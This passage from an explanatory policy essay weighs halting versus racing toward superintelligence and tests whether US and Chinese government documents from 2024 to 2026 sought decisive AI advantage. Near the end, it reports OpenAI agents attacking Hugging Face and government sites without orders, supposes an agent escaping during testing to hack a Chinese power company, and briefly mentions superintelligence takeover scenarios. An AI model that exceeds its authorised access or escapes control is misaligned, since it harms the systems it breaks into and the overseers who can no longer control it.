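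Scher and colleagues also argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to justify a halt. This depends on how dangerous the halt would be. If it cut the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 2 per cent but caused a 5 per cent chance of permanent dictatorship, the total risk would be about 7 per cent, and the halt would be better for someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad. If the chance of dictatorship were 10 per cent, the total would be about 12 per cent and the halt would be worse. Scher and colleagues would object that carrying on carries a far greater risk of dictatorship than a halt does. If they are right, the argument works even for people who think alignment is fairly easy, but the chance of dictatorship is at least as hard to estimate as the chance of extinction.

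### Would China keep an agreement?

Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to suspect each other of hiding chips, and they do not assume that China would keep its word. They therefore want each government to make its own checks for secret violations. A country could also openly leave the agreement and, because its chips would still exist, might be able to build superintelligence quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could make that take a decade or more, but the team decided against this so that people could keep using current AI.

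*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. The players representing China usually took safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States, and the companies were more irresponsible than either. But good safety work was often undone when a country that was behind started a war to prevent its rival from locking in the rival's values. Players can only act out what they think China would do, so this is weak evidence about Beijing. The sessions do suggest that an agreement would have to reassure the country that was behind, as well as detect cheating.

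### Is a state a safer holder of power than a company?

Scher and colleagues say that, under current conditions, a private company will probably build superintelligence first and perhaps one to ten people will control it. Aschenbrenner used a similar worry to argue for a government project. Forethought's work on coups suggests that such a project could just move the danger from companies to the government, since it also lists heads of state and generals as likely plotters.

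Forethought has also published arguments for governments taking the lead. *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first AGI project becomes something like a world government, which is close to Bostrom's singleton. It argues that this possibility makes it more desirable for a coalition of democratic governments to run the project under a temporary agreement, with credible promises not to violate the sovereignty of countries outside the coalition. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) says that most of the benefit would come from giving such a project a monopoly on AGI and making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

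These are answers to different questions, so they do not strictly contradict the organisation's doubts about a single Western project. If several governments ran a project together, the others could object to a coup in one of them. But the objection to a monopoly would still apply, because the other members would need some way to stop the country hosting the data centres. Forethought has also considered narrower measures, such as limiting AI's ability to do AI research while encouraging its use in forecasting, and a one-month American pause during which governments would meet to draft treaties.

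Barnett and Scher reject the national project, but they think it would be easier to stop because fewer developers would have to agree. Davidson and colleagues want several independent suppliers so that no group has the only advanced AI. If the laboratories merged and no halt followed, one group would hold the power that Davidson and colleagues want to divide.

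## Did governments make decisive advantage their goal?

Aschenbrenner's national project and MIRI's worldwide halt would both need governments to carry them out. From October 2024 to November 2026, American presidents signed a series of documents promising to lead, dominate or achieve supremacy in AI. Words like these are cheap, and politicians use them about steel and shipbuilding too. Four tests help to show whether officials meant anything like a decisive strategic or military advantage:

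- Did they name AGI or superintelligence?
- Did they claim that a lead could be decisive or permanent?
- Did they make a lead of that kind their goal?
- Did they commit money or legal authority to getting it?

A government seriously trying to win a decisive advantage would probably pass all four, though it might keep some of its reasons secret.

### From leadership to dominance

On 24 October 2024, President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted the United States to "lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" and told agencies to protect American AI from foreign spies, in order "to maintain a lead in foundational capabilities". He didn't say how large the lead should be. He mentioned "a decisive edge" only when describing older technologies such as radar, the Global Positioning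 System and nuclear propulsion.

Biden did not mention AGI, though he expected AI to become "more powerful and general-purpose". He came closest to the idea of an intelligence explosion in his instructions for safety tests. The government's AI Safety Institute was to test at least two leading models before their release, if the companies agreed. It would check, among other dangers, whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons, or "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities". Biden treated AI that builds better AI as a hazard, while Aschenbrenner had described it as the way to win.

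Biden gave agencies dozens of tasks and deadlines but told them to use "existing authorities" for investments and to assess whether they needed new ones. He made attracting skilled foreigners a national security priority, though the Harrises later regarded them as a difficult security problem. The memorandum has a classified annex, so its public text may not be the whole policy.

Three days after taking office, President Trump replaced "lead" with "dominance". The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) made it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order doesn't define dominance, but "sustain" implies that America already had it. Nobody thought American AI could disarm China in January 2025, so "dominance" must mean something more like being well ahead in the industry. The order is two pages long and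 provides no new money. Trump told his advisers to write an action plan within 180 days and to review everything the government had done under Biden's 2023 order on AI, including the memorandum.

Vice President JD Vance took the same message to an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February. He said the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as power plants and chip factories. He wanted American AI to remain the world's "gold standard" and other countries to choose the United States as their partner. He also promised to keep adversaries from acquiring dangerous AI capabilities. He did not mention AGI or say what the United States could do to a rival after winning.

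Trump's advisers published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. They wrote that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that whoever had "the largest AI ecosystem" would set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". An ecosystem here means the companies, chips, models and customers that depend on one another. These benefits could be very large, but a country can have military benefits without being able to defeat everyone else. *Winning the Race* did not claim that a lead would be permanent, and it did not mention AGI or superintelligence.

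Most of the plan consists of recommendations to agencies, such as faster permits for data centres and tighter enforcement of chip controls. One recommendation is for the Pentagon to arrange in advance for priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency. This resembles a small part of the congressional commission's proposal, which would have given the AGI programme priority over other orders all the time.

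Trump used even stronger language in his December order on state AI laws, describing the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote in the opening of the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), that AI leadership would promote American "dominance across many domains". But he used this argument to attack state regulations, including a Colorado ban on algorithmic discrimination, which have little to do with disarming a nuclear power.

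### A Manhattan Project for science

Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025, a year after the congressional commission asked for a Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) opens by placing the United States "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. Trump compared the mission with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its intended product was not AGI.

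The Department of Energy runs 17 national laboratories, which have supercomputers and decades of experimental data. Under the Genesis Mission, the department would combine these in a single platform and use them to train AI models for particular sciences. AI agents would suggest hypotheses and plan experiments, and robotic laboratories would carry some of them out. The department would then use the results to train better models. It had 60 days to list at least 20 problems for the platform to work on, in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to demonstrate the platform on one of them.

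This loop looks a little like an intelligence explosion, because the models help produce the data that improves them. But it runs at the speed of physical experiments, and its purpose is to improve science, with better AI as a means. A fusion model doesn't need to be good at everything people can do.

The programme could still have military results. Some of the department's laboratories design nuclear weapons, and Aschenbrenner expected AI's military advantage to come from faster weapons research. The Genesis order comes closer to that part of his argument than any other official text up to the end of 2025, but it leaves out superintelligence and does not claim that the resulting lead would be decisive.

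Trump made the work subject to available funding. In December 2025 the department announced $320 million for AI tools and data for science. As a share of the economy, the Manhattan Project's annual cost at its peak was about 300 times that amount. Later funding may have narrowed the gap, and the laboratories already had computers and staff, but the initial funding was on the scale of a large research programme.

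### Congress studies AGI

Congress mentioned AGI in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. The act required the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, to study AI more advanced than anything the department uses. The committee must examine which technologies might lead to AGI, how far adversaries have got, and how the armed forces should adopt and govern such systems. It must report to Congress by the end of January 2027.

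Congress did not tell the committee to build or buy AGI, or say that the first country to have it would gain a decisive advantage. Mitre had recommended roughly this kind of study to the Senate that March. The study is much cheaper than the programme the congressional commission wanted, and it would be useful whether the government later decided to race or to negotiate.

Some claims at the 2025 hearings were bolder. At the June House hearing where Beall said nobody could win a superintelligence race, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he expected truly transformative AI by the end of 2026. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to follow human values and the law.

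In May, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had given the Senate Commerce Committee a different account of winning. He said the outcome would depend on whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely, and that whoever got there first would be "difficult to supplant". The lasting advantage he described requires neither AGI nor an intelligence explosion. It arises because a country that has built its networks with one supplier's equipment finds it expensive to switch.

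Committees invite witnesses who disagree with each other, so testimony is weak evidence of what Congress wants. But the hearings show that some members took AGI and the fear of losing control of it seriously.

| Text | AGI or superintelligence named? | Lead called decisive or permanent? | Such a lead made a goal? | Money or authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | No | No | No, only "a lead" | Orders to agencies under existing powers |
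| Trump's order, January 2025 | No | No | Unclear, because "dominance" has no definition | An order to write a plan |
| Vance's Paris speech, February 2025 | No | No | No, only to stay ahead | None |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No | No, but with "broad economic and military benefits" | Unclear, "global dominance" | Recommendations to agencies |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | No | No | Unclear, "global technology dominance" | A programme under the Department of Energy |
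| Defence authorisation act, December 2025 | AGI | No | No | A committee to study it |
| Congressional hearings, 2025 | Both, by some speakers | By some witnesses | No common position | None |

None of these texts passes all four tests. The documents that demand dominance don't mention AGI. Only one law does, and it doesn't demand dominance. No official document connects the two as a policy of seeking decisive advantage, though a reader could interpret them together that way.

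### Winning customers or subduing rivals

Much of the confusion comes from the word "dominance". In business it usually means a large market share, such as Google's in web search, but in strategy it can mean the power to make a rival give in.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI adviser, mostly used the business meaning. In 2025 he proposed judging the race by market share. By that measure, the United States wins if the world runs on American chips and models, and loses if the world runs on Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's models. The Action Plan follows this logic when it recommends exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies so that they don't buy from China.

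Sacks preferred this measure because he thought predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong. In August 2025 he argued that the leading models were clustering at about the same level of performance, whereas in theory one of them should have improved itself and left the rest far behind. If Sacks was right, no country was about to get a decisive strategic advantage, and selling more was a sensible way to compete. His evidence predates the acceleration that Amodei reported in September 2026, but even that acceleration didn't leave one company alone in the lead.

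The two kinds of dominance can exist separately. A secret superintelligence that its owner never sold would have no market share, but in Bostrom's account it might take over the world. Conversely, American companies could supply 80 per cent of the world's AI while China's best models trailed by only six months and its nuclear submarines remained as safe as before.

They can also require opposite policies. Suppose that American data centres have 10 units of computing power, all from American chips, and Chinese data centres have 2, all from Chinese chips. American chips provide 10 of the 12 units, or 83 per cent. If American companies then sell China another 2 units, their share rises to 12 out of 14, or 86 per cent, but American data centres go from having five times as much computing power as Chinese ones to having 2.5 times as much. An official who wanted to raise market share would support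 the sale, and Amodei would oppose it.

The Trump administration has acted on both views. It allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, but tightened the restrictions in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in the article, said officials in Beijing had noticed divisions inside the administration over the new curbs.

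Market share does bring some power, because a country that relies on American models has to worry that Washington will cut it off. But that threat works best against customers, and the rival that most concerns American strategists is trying hard not to depend on American models.

### Is the Chinese state racing to AGI?

Some Chinese documents do mention general AI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, said that China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, which would include an ordinary chatbot. A month later the city government of Beijing published measures to promote it. American and Chinese officials could therefore disagree in good faith, with the Americans finding an AGI policy in these texts and the Chinese denying that it was there.

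Chinese companies have been much less ambiguous about their goals. DeepSeek was already aiming for AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was only a starting point and artificial superintelligence was the final goal.

The Chinese state also treats AI as a strategic technology. In early 2025 it set up a fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion, to invest in AI. Around the same time, The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. China's armed forces have planned for years for "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps find targets, make decisions and control unmanned weapons, none of which requires AGI.

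The closest known Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project is a programme for making chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret state programme had built a prototype of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced circuits. People who knew about the programme compared it with the Manhattan Project. The prototype had not yet produced working chips, and the government hoped to have some by 2028. This is good evidence that Chinese leaders will spend heavily and secretly on a technology they consider vital, and that in this case they wanted independence from American suppliers.

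China's main national plans are about using AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for intelligent devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government, but sets no target date for AGI. Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI that April, where he stressed applications and self-reliance in chips and basic software, and warned of unprecedented risks. The adoption targets for 2030 suggest that Beijing did not expect superintelligence to give any country a decisive advantage by 2028.

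The $8 billion fund is also less than 2 per cent of the $500 billion planned for Stargate in the United States, though Chinese local governments and state banks provide much more.

Chinese regulators also discouraged companies from buying some of Nvidia's chips in 2025, even though Chinese laboratories were short of computing power. A government that expected the race to end in two or three years would probably have bought every chip it could get, whereas one planning to compete for decades might well accept weaker models now to help its own chipmakers grow. The policy is consistent with the Brookings description of China running several other AI races.

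VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He could be right whether or not Beijing is aiming for AGI, because a country that expects to catch up has little reason to accept limits that would keep it in second place.

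China's leaders want to be ahead in AI, and several Chinese companies want to build AGI or something more capable. But the Chinese documents don't say that the first country to build it will be able to dominate the rest, and there is no public evidence of a national crash programme to build it. A secret programme is possible, given what Reuters found about chips, but it would need a great many chips, which China has struggled to make or import.

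### When all AI became "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", which made it much harder to tell what American officials mean by superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* describes the order as an attempt to improve the technology's image. In one poll, 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI, and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community.

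The new term covers exactly the technologies that federal law already called AI. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026) gives the definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. This may include software that predicts when a truck will need new tyres. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. Until Congress passes one, an official can meet the easiest of the four tests, naming superintelligence, just by following the order to use the term.

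The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's AI work, said the office's mission was to use "sovereign Super Intelligence to ensure decisive military superiority across every domain", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Taken literally, this statement passes three of the tests, because Stanley names superintelligence, calls the advantage decisive and makes it a goal. No other statement by an American official in this period comes as close to describing a decisive military advantage.

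But the office kept the same programmes, which the Pentagon said would "continue uninterrupted under the new banner". They include Maven, a system that helps analysts and commanders identify targets and make sense of large amounts of data. The Navy has asked for "Super Intelligence" ideas for arranging equipment inside its next attack submarine. Armed forces have long wanted decisive superiority, usually in a particular war. Stanley's sentence would matter more if it had come with new money, or if he had said that such superiority included making China's nuclear weapons useless.

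An order from June 2026 also combines ambitious language with routine work. Trump promised to strengthen "our global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2026) and told officials to improve the cyber defences of national security systems and work with companies to protect American technology from theft. Aschenbrenner would have approved of these security measures, but they would be worth having even without a race.

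### An accord and a task force

Trump also announced a White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. The Associated Press reported that the companies would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* says it effectively lets the companies police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

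Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force. He had said he would model it on the Space Force, the military service he founded in his first term. The Space Force has its own troops, satellites and budget, whereas the Super Intelligence Force is a group of senior officials who coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. Trump said its task was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

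Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force. He is a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that they report directly to Trump and his chief of staff.

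Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "The risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). This is the argument for racing, but he did not say first to what. His group has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do about them, and Trump announced no budget for building anything. Putting the intelligence chief in charge could still help a government worried about spies in AI companies or about China's progress.

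The Justice Department set up its own task force in October and announced it on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force's job is to coordinate prosecutions and lawsuits, including cases against foreign states that misuse American AI. The department's memo says that American leadership in AI must "be safeguarded against compromise". The goal is to protect an existing lead, much as Biden had asked in 2024.

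### Talking to the other side

American officials were promising supremacy while also talking to China about AI. Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House said the two leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though Chinese statements continued to call it AI.

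The channel could reduce one of the dangers in Hendrycks's theory of mutual sabotage. If an American company's AI agent escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take it for an American attack and respond in kind. A quick and believable explanation could prevent that. The example is plausible because OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face without orders.

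Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for such a channel to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected them to concentrate on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Each side would also have to admit some embarrassing mistakes by its own laboratories to a rival.

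Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced AI models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" but have no illusions about their differences.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). According to the same article, China's state news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to cooperate to keep AI under human control. Two years earlier, Biden and Xi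 had affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described goes well beyond that, but he didn't say what counts as a major action or how either side would check that the other was complying.

An agreement to involve humans in military AI decisions would prevent some accidents and might slow an attack by machines that act faster than people can, but it would not stop a country from building superintelligence first. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes the two countries as still competing for AI supremacy. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Trump said at the regional summit in the same city that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation that would control or stifle AI. Bessent said Washington would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to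 China, whose Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures days before the summit.

Kissinger and Allison hoped in 2023 for private talks between the two leaders about AI arms control. Three years later the leaders were meeting regularly and discussing AI, but they had not agreed to limit the size of training runs, allow inspections or slow down. These are the measures that would matter most if a lead could be decisive.

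### Is a government project visible yet?

Aschenbrenner forecast a government project by 2027 or 2028. As of late November 2026, it is too early to call that forecast wrong, but some of the steps he described should be starting to appear.

The frightening demonstration of AI's abilities that he expected has arguably happened. The attack on Hugging Face came in July 2026, and OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government portal and several US government sites, according to Veja. But the leading companies have not merged under the government. Six of them signed a voluntary accord, and the president gave a small group of officials four months to write a report.

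There is also no sign of the money such a project would need. A secret project could draw on classified budgets, but the trillion-dollar training cluster that Aschenbrenner foresaw would cost about ten years of all American intelligence spending, which is roughly $100 billion a year. The government could instead use clusters that companies had paid for, which would be much harder for outsiders to notice. Even then, thousands of employees would have to keep the project secret in an industry where leaks are common.

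Democracies haven't formed the inner alliance either. In June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its newest models, with no exception for those from allied countries.

That order is nevertheless the strongest sign that the government could take more control. Officials decided who could use Anthropic's best systems, and the company obeyed the same day. They didn't need to own the company, move its researchers to a secure site or train a model themselves. If this becomes normal, Washington could gain much of the power that Aschenbrenner wanted it to have while private companies kept building and paying for the models. A president could also use such power for other purposes, and the courts and Congress would have less to inspect than if Congress had voted to create a project.

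Two official documents could change the answer to this question early in 2027. The Pentagon's committee on AGI has to report to Congress by 31 January, and Clayton's 120 days, counted from Trump's announcement, end on 1 February.
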